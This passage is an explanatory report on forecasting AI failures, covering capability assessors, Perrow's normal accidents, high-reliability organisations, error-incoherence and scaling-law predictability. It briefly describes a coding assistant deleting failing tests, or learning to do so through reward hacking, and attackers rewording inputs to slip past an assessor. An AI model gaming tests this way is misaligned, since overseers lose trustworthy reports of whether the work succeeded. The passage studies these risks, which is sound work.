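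Most of the assessors performed about as well as chance. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. Only a few pairs did noticeably better, with values near 0.7. The best pairs did well with a tolerance of 20%, but this is a modest test because the best language model already got 75% of the questions right without an assessor. The valid region shrank drastically with a tolerance of 10%, and with tolerances stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor.

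The same assessors did even worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues applied them to BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of tasks, and the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best. These results are poor for anyone who wants to rely on an assessor today, but they come from basic methods that the researchers published as a baseline for others to beat. They therefore give only an upper bound on how unpredictable the models are.

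### Predicting from what a task demands

The assessors may have done poorly because they learned which wordings go with failure instead of what makes a task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), that scores the demands of each task on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual and how long the task is. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved without her knowledge may score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

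The scales run from 0 to "5 or above", and their meaning doesn't depend on which AI systems exist. The version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* published in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) ties each level l to a group of 10^l people. At level 3, for instance, the chance that at least one person in a group of 1,000 gets the task right should be more than 95%. A language model assigns the scores using written rubrics, and the researchers checked a sample of the scores against human judgements.

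Zhou and colleagues scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and ran 15 language models on them. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A simple way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task is to compare its abilities with the task's demands. If a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For their main results, they trained a random forest on the 18 demands and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer.

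They compared this assessor with one that they made by training a small LLaMA model on the text of the questions, and another that used numerical representations of the words. Each assessor faced unseen questions from familiar tasks, then tasks that were missing from its training data, and finally entire missing benchmarks. The average AUROCs, which give more weight to the more accurate language models, were:

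| Test questions | Task demands | Trained LLaMA model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand scores made little difference on familiar tasks but helped on new benchmarks, where the assessor that used word representations did slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that the assessor's success on familiar tasks came from patterns that didn't carry over.

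The demand-based assessor's predictions worsened more for some models than for others. For GPT-4o, its AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. It fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering and the most accurate of the 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data. They had only 20 benchmarks, many of which made quite different demands, and few questions hard enough to show where the best models fail. They expect broader data to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't shown this. Reaching that level would also require harder questions each time the models improve.

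Calibration held up better. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A 4-point gap is small for somebody choosing between two chatbots, but too large for a firm that wants to keep failures below 1%. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which was involved in the work, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and a large LLaMA model. That figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks rather than the share of predictions that were right.

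ADeLe also provides some evidence on models newer than those in the 2024 study of easy tasks. Microsoft reports that o1 and GPT-5 improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but that their performance still declines as demands rise. An assessor can use that decline to predict performance, but it doesn't show that the newer models have stopped failing on easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues observe in the *Nature* version that the success rates of the models they tested fell short of 100% even at demand level 0, because a model still has to understand the question and realise that it should answer.

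### New tasks and attackers

An assessor learns from tasks that people have already given the system, so its estimates may be wrong for a new kind of task. An attacker can deliberately send inputs for which those estimates are wrong. Zhou and colleagues accept the first part of this objection, writing that assessors have generally extrapolated poorly.

They reply that a new task is often a new combination of familiar demands. The software firm can estimate how much arithmetic, legal knowledge and attention to detail a tax calculator requires, even if it has never asked its assistant to write one. This helped on new benchmarks, although less for o1 than for GPT-4o. Another option is to treat unfamiliarity as a reason to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Patricia Drapal and others that combines a detector of novel inputs with a predictor of failure. The drawback is that people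 then have to handle many new tasks that the system could have done.

Most of this evidence, though, concerns questions with a right answer, whereas a coding assistant takes a long series of actions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also mention a report that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of an AI software engineer. The firm also cares about more than ability. An assistant that deletes a failing test may be able to fix the code, so a profile of its abilities wouldn't predict the deletion. To predict it, the firm would need to know the assistant's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a secondary author on the ADeLe paper who warns that he may be biased, describes propensities as a particularly exciting extension of the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure them.

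Attackers are harder to deal with than new tasks. Nobody wrote the new benchmarks to fool an assessor, but an attacker may try to. If the firm's assessor recognises date calculations by words such as "date" and "month", an attacker can avoid those words by asking assistant B to sort unpaid invoices by how late they are. Demand scores should be harder to evade because they depend on what the task requires. But the language model that assigns them has to read the attacker's text, which may mislead it too.

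The validity envelope can also contain failures, because Zhou and colleagues define it by the expected validity of the cases inside it, which is an average. Assistant B's 10 failures on the 1,700 tasks that the firm lets it do could be inside the envelope, and an attacker could reuse them, just as an attacker could reuse the spiked model's bad query.

Rare failures are especially hard to predict because an assessor can't learn from examples it has never seen. Even a random sample the size of the ADeLe collection would almost certainly contain no case of a one-in-a-million failure. Developers can get more examples by paying testers to look for harmful inputs, then train the assessor on what the testers find. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that predicting such inputs would help researchers find vulnerabilities on a large scale. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same predictions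 but expect defenders to gain more, because defenders can fix the problems before release. An assessor trained on the testers' examples will still be most reliable for attacks that resemble them.

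## The case that failures are accidents of complexity

An assessor estimates whether one system will succeed at one task. But the software firm's coding assistant works alongside a test server, a billing database, an overnight job scheduler and a dozen programmers, and some failures involve several of these at once. Suppose the assistant correctly renames a column in the database, and a scheduled job that still uses the old name then writes zeros into 4,000 invoices. The assistant did its task and the scheduler ran its job on time, so an assessor could have correctly forecast success for both without predicting the invoice errors.

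The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. By "normal" he meant that in some technologies accidents, even if they are rare, follow from the structure of the system, so better parts and more careful operators cannot eliminate them.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

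Perrow's introductory example is someone trying to get to a job interview. Another member of the household has left a glass coffee pot on the stove until it cracked. Making coffee in an old pot takes so long that the applicant rushes out and locks the keys inside. A friend has borrowed the spare key. The neighbour's car has a broken generator, a labour dispute has stopped the buses, and so many people want taxis that none is free. Any one of these mishaps alone would have been a nuisance, and nobody would have foreseen how a coffee pot and a bus company could affect each other.

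A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. If trouble passes only along a familiar sequence, as on an assembly line, Perrow calls the interactions linear. Coupling is about slack. In a tightly coupled system, the failure of one part quickly affects the next, because there is no spare time, stock or alternative route between them. Perrow placed whole industries on a grid with these two properties as its axes:

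| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power plants, aircraft, military early-warning systems |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

Normal accidents need both unfamiliar interactions and tight coupling, because people take time to work out an unfamiliar interaction and a tightly coupled system doesn't give them any. Universities are full of unplanned interactions, but they are loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. A failing dam leaves little time to react, but everybody understands what the water will do. Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage the combination well because, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) puts it, an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised. Operators who face surprises need the freedom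 to improvise, while a tightly coupled process needs central control so that everyone acts quickly and in step.

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. As heat built up, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then failed to close. The valve's light on the control panel depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not on its position, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water was escaping through it, but the gauge they relied on showed a high water level, so they cut back the emergency supply to avoid overfilling the system. Part of the reactor core melted.

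If the valve had been shut, cutting back the water might have been sensible. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

### Why testing falls behind

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, because each part can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950, so ten times as many parts make 110 times as many pairs. A tester who spends an hour on each pair and works 40 hours a week would need a little over a week for the smaller system and nearly two and a half years for the larger one. Testing every pair would still miss any failure that needs three parts to go wrong together, and 100 parts make 161,700 groups of three. Each group may also behave differently depending on the order and timing of events.

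Most pairs in a real system never affect each other, so these figures are upper limits. But the tester has to know which pairs she can leave out, and in a normal accident people are wrong about which pairs affect each other.

Engineers can reduce the number of pairs. If they divide the 100 parts into ten modules of ten, and let the modules exchange data only through one controlled connection each, there are 45 pairs of parts inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in total, a tenth of the original number. A coding assistant can undo this reduction. If it can log in to the database, the test server and the scheduler, it becomes a path between modules that the firm had kept apart, and nobody has specified what may pass along that path.

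### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts studied several of them, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations had expert staff, prioritised safety, paid attention to small problems and learned from them. They also used redundancy, meaning more than one part or person for the same job. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Authority moves downwards in an emergency, so even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. La Porte and his colleagues concluded that the right practices and attitudes could prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

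Examples could not settle this dispute. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long decline in crashes proves him wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses with nuclear weapons, which a reader can take as evidence of either luck or robust defences.

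Leveson and colleagues think both sides misdescribe the systems they argue about. If Perrow's grid were right, industries with complex interactions and tight coupling would have the most accidents. But commercial aviation, which has both, has a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which is lower on the grid, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

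The grid also treats an industry as if all its systems had the same design. Perrow put space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but spacecraft engineers deliberately choose conservative, loosely coupled designs. Air traffic control is safe because its designers also kept it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Its safety therefore doesn't show that good practices can make a tightly coupled system safe.

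Leveson and colleagues also object that the high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good records and then looked for what these had in common, which doesn't show that the common features caused the good records. They add that those organisations had unusual advantages. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the staff knew nearly everything technical about their work and that the processes were relatively stable. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. Safety was also the purpose of the work, or at least didn't conflict with it, since an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. The software firm has none of these advantages. Nobody comes close to fully understanding how its assistant works, the supplier may replace the model within months, and the firm bought the assistant to write code faster, a goal that can conflict with safety.

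Even the seaman's authority depends on aborted landings being safe. He can only abort a landing, which is almost always safe because a carrier usually has little traffic around it. Pilots at busy airports can also abandon a landing, but some have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, a stop button for the coding assistant is a good safeguard only if stopping is safe, and it may not be safe to stop halfway through a change to the billing database.

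### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

According to Leveson and colleagues, Perrow and his opponents both assume that accidents begin when something fails. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and neither property implies the other.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which was normal and which engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a sign that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had failed to consider how the legs and the engine control would interact.

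This limits what redundancy can do. Each joint in the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal as a backup. In the cold of January 1986, the first seal failed and led the second to fail too. The backup had helped persuade managers that the launch was safe. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Perrow took such cases to show that safety measures add complexity and so make new accidents possible. Leveson and colleagues agree about redundancy but reject the general conclusion, because engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or install an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous combination of actions. The software firm could give its assistant a copy of the billing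 database instead of the original, which would prevent the accident with the invoices even if nobody had predicted it.

In their view, no industry is bound to have accidents, because the risk depends on the particular design. They still credit Perrow with identifying complexity and coupling as what makes a design risky, since nobody can thoroughly analyse or test a highly complex system before using it.

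### Complex systems thinking in AI

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Matthijs Maas that AI systems, even narrow ones, are prone to normal accidents.

AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact at high speed, their designers have objectives other than safety, and developers race each other to release them. Each of these problems suggests a remedy, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several: making the systems easier to interpret, keeping them out of functions that society depends on, and restricting their autonomy or speed.

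*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's approach to AI, argues that many AI safety efforts confuse safety with better performance. This confusion shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and customers, even though safety is a property of the whole system of people and machines. In the database example, the assistant renamed the column correctly, so a lower error rate would not have prevented the failure.

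Hendrycks adds that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. The plausible wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues found in their study of easy tasks may be an example.

A single model can also be a complex system. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that is hard to predict from the dynamics of its parts. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear as models grow.) Chemists understand the water molecule very well, but it is hard to predict waves from that knowledge. Similarly, anyone can calculate what one artificial neuron will do with a given input, but they can't predict from that alone what the network will write.

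Researchers discover many of a model's behaviours after training it. Engineers once added a special mechanism to summarising programs so that they would copy names from the source text. Language models built on the transformer, the type of network behind most current ones, learned to copy without such a mechanism, although its designers were aiming for efficient computation. Conversely, several designs meant to exploit long documents often failed to do so. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can find new behaviours, because people write benchmarks for behaviours they already have in mind. Researchers found out by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarise an article followed by "TL;DR", and only then could they test how well it did so.

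Their proposal is to look for simple rules that predict some feature of the output from the input, such as whether the text will get stuck in a loop. They measure how much a rule explains by the mutual information between the output and the rule's prediction:

I = H(output) − H(output | prediction),

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the output. If a model answers half its inputs in French and half in German, a rule that always predicts the language correctly saves one bit per output. An assessor is a rule of this kind in which the feature is success.

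Holtzman and colleagues are more optimistic than Perrow, because a model is much easier to study than a brain or a power plant. Researchers with access to a model can store its complete state and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Nobody could rerun the Three Mile Island accident from the moment before the pumps stopped. The advantage shrinks once the model is part of a larger AI system, because the firm running the system can't store the state of its customers or of the internet.

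### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured one aspect of how models fail. They ask whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal. They expect the second kind of failure to resemble industrial accidents.

Their method is to give a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

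error = bias² + variance.

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

Suppose a question has four options and the right one is A. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences from it, which is 2 for any wrong option. A model that picks evenly at random has an average answer of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so its bias² is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each single answer is also 0.75 away from the average by the same measure, so the variance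 is 0.75 too. The table compares this model with two others:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Evenly at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence. This measure is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so a model with a small total error can score high with very little inconsistent error.

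The share still matters for prediction and security. Error-incoherence is 0 for the spiked model, which always fails on the same few queries, and close to 1 for the even model, which fails equally rarely on every query. An assessor could in principle learn to recognise the queries the spiked model fails on, and an attacker could reuse them. But an assessor that sees only the query cannot tell which of the even model's attempts will fail.

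### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks came from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench (bugs to fix in real software projects). They also asked safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. They used an error measure based on probabilities for their main results on multiple-choice questions, but squared error gave similar results.

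Errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, on every task and for every leading model the researchers measured. Question difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer about hard questions. So the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

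However, telling a model to think for longer by raising its reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives the model more chances to correct itself, but the companies haven't published how their budgets work.

How error-incoherence changes with model size depends on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama3 models did not on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

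The clearest effect of size comes from a toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, they ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. They also cite a 2023 survey in which eleven people rated more intelligent animals, machines and organisations as less coherent. With so few raters, the survey is mostly evidence of how a few people use those words.

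### Averaging repeated attempts

If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, averaging several attempts should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts for independent attempts.

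Averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the total error from 0.2 to 0.04 for the model that picks A nine times in ten, but it would change nothing for the model that always picks B. Extra attempts by the same model, like Challenger's second seal, protect against independent failures but not against a shared cause. Different models share some errors too, which limits how much using them helps. An attacker who has found a query that fails every time has found a bias, so averaging won't stop the attack.

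Averaging is also harder for actions than for answers. The firm can ask its assistant for nine versions of a change and compare them before installing one, but if the assistant deletes the billing records, the first attempt already removes them. Hägele and colleagues expect that agents will often be unable to correct their errors by averaging, because many real-world actions are irreversible.

### What the measurements mean

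In a 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the paper's original term, "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a plan. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs and might pursue a harmful goal very competently. The same definition makes a rock perfectly coherent, because it always does the same thing.

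RobertM also finds the evidence on size mixed at best. In one set of Gemma3 results, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In the toy experiment, the small networks had a high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. RobertM does think the finding about longer tasks was worth reporting.

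A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. It also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Its abstract still suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

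Another critic accepts that longer reasoning correlates with more varied answers but doubts that the experiments reveal anything about the models. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The questions would then cause longer attempts to vary more, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation would still be useful to the software firm, since it implies that repeating a task is most informative when the assistant's attempts are long.

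Hägele and colleagues also mostly measured one model working alone, whereas Perrow's theory is about interactions between parts. A model that gives different answers to the same question is closer to an unreliable component than to a normal accident, which can happen even when the parts behave consistently, as they did when Mars Polar Lander crashed. The paper therefore supports the view that some AI failures will look accidental, but it does not test whether they come from interactions.

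Hägele and colleagues emphasise that their findings may not extend to tasks with badly specified goals. They believe none of their tasks had one, since the researchers actually wanted a correct answer or a working repair. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that the second part will come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly. For example, a coding assistant rewarded in training for passing tests might learn to delete failing tests every time. Its errors would then be consistent, so averaging repeated attempts would not reduce them.

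## Does scale make new abilities and rare behaviour harder to forecast?

The software firm's supplier may soon replace the model behind the coding assistant with one trained on more compute. Before giving the new model access to the billing database, the firm would like to know what the model will be able to do and what it might do once in a million requests. The firm can't learn either from a scaling law, which forecasts only the average loss.

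Ganguli and colleagues think this mix of a predictable average and unpredictable details also explains why AI companies build larger models without knowing which new abilities the models will have. The companies can forecast the overall gain, which makes the investment less risky.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Three-digit addition is a clear example of an ability that appeared abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Something similar happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

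The loss can stay smooth through such a change because any one skill helps a model predict only a tiny part of the text. Suppose one word in a million is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those words falls from 5 to 0 as the model learns to add. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

Some abilities can surprise developers even when they improve without a sudden jump. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, though they think nobody should use a language model for this. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for the largest model, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts have used. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS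 was 1.92. A developer who never thought to test this task would not have known that the model could do it or that its predictions had this bias.

Harmful tendencies can also grow smoothly with scale. In the same paper, the models' text became steadily more toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful, as the models got larger. A developer who measured toxicity in small models could have expected more of it in larger ones.

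### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

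"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The amount of training computation at which an ability appeared often differed between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, whereas Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23, five times as many, so a developer who assumed that LaMDA would improve at the same point as GPT-3 would have been wrong.

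Small experiments could also mislead developers about which techniques were worth using. Training models on tasks phrased as instructions made them worse at new tasks if they had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but helped at around 100 billion. A company that had tried the technique only on small models might have dropped it. (Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so this threshold wasn't fixed either.)

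Even a model's own developers can misread a failure. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause and recommended trying a different kind of model. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without making that change.

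In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps can come from how researchers score the answers, and from tests with too few questions to detect a low success rate.

Consider a task with 30 steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p^30:

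| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 97% |

Per-step accuracy could rise steadily from one model to the next while the score for the whole task stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The limited size of the test makes the jump look even sharper. At a per-step accuracy of 0.80, a test with 200 tasks has about a 78% chance of recording no successes, so the researchers would probably report that the model lacked the ability.

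Wei and colleagues had already considered a version of this explanation. They took six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice and there is no partial credit. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

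A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps but not all. One kind of evidence for the remaining jumps is that training the same model with different random seeds (the numbers that set its starting point) can produce two separate groups of results instead of one cluster around an average.

The jump in whole-task success matters to a defender even when it comes entirely from how the task is scored. If an attack needs 30 steps, an attacker gains little from an AI system that completes 29 of them. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 turns an attack that nearly always fails (about 4% success) into one that usually works. The jump matters less if the attacker can retry unnoticed, since even a 4% success rate gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A firm that detects failed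 attempts and locks the attacker out therefore gains more time than one that doesn't.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument also gives a reason to track per-step accuracy as an early warning, since it can rise long before the whole-task score moves. But forecasting the whole-task score this way requires a very precise estimate of per-step accuracy. If the firm expects the next model's per-step accuracy to be 0.97, give or take 0.01, its forecast for the whole task ranges from 29% to 55%. The calculation also assumes that a model never corrects its own mistakes, though many agents now can.

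### Predicting scores from smaller models

Multiple-choice tests have no chain of steps, yet their scores are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. It follows the probability a model gives to the correct answer through each calculation that leads to the final score.

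Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The score therefore also depends on how probability moves among the wrong answers as models grow, and the trend for the correct answer doesn't show this.

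The researchers measured how closely each question's score tracked training compute. In a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The share fell to 40% when they divided that probability by the total for the available options, and fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because a shift towards one wrong answer may change the result on one question but not on another.

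This finding complicates the earlier advice to use smoother metrics. The Brier score gives partial credit for a probability close to the right one, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and it recovered little of the lost predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude, so they don't know whether the forecasts would be accurate enough.

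How often do task scores follow a simple trend? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. The usual formula is

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the task score, x is a measure of loss, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the data. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, larger models sometimes did worse, or performance went up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend.

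The trend could also depend on choices that seem unimportant. Researchers compare models trained on different data by measuring their loss on a common sample of text. One training dataset seemed to produce better results than another on a question-answering task when the sample was ordinary web text, but the ranking reversed when the sample was computer code, even though the models and the task were the same.

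Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and found that the groups' trends differed on three. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend only because its models' losses were too similar, and a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Some apparent unpredictability therefore comes from the experiment rather than the models.

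The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and one way of forecasting, and other methods have done better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the past scores of many models and from their losses on individual words. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for conventional curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. Even with an average error of 2 points, though, a forecast could be far off for the particular task a defender worries about.

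Another approach is to forecast in stages. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts the loss on each task's answers from compute, converts each loss to an accuracy with an S-shaped curve, and then combines the accuracies into an overall score. For one model, the predicted score was 0.3837, close to the measured 0.3865. The score covers 22 tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

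*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals more directly with tasks that small models cannot yet do. It gives the models hints of varying strength and fits a single curve that relates their scores to compute and hint strength. It then uses the curve to forecast how a larger model would score with no hints. This could reveal a trend among models that would all score near zero without help.

A defender may care more about the best model anyone could build with a given amount of compute than about the next model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well such a model could score by fitting a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute, using about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026. With 10^24 operations of initial training, the estimated attainable accuracy is 83% on a test of following instructions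 and 54% on the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. These limits can move as developers find better ways to refine a trained model, so a defender would have to keep updating the estimates.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

All of these methods compare different models. A developer could also watch a single model during training for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tests this on one simple ability called induction. When a word reappears, a model with this ability can predict that the word that followed it last time will follow it again.

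Researchers already knew that induction depends on an earlier development, in which part of the network learns to look at the preceding word. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each ability appeared. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the precursor. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs.

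A threshold on the overall loss was as good as the precursor at ranking the runs by when induction would appear. But it gave much less warning, typically only 50 steps, and by then the change was already under way.

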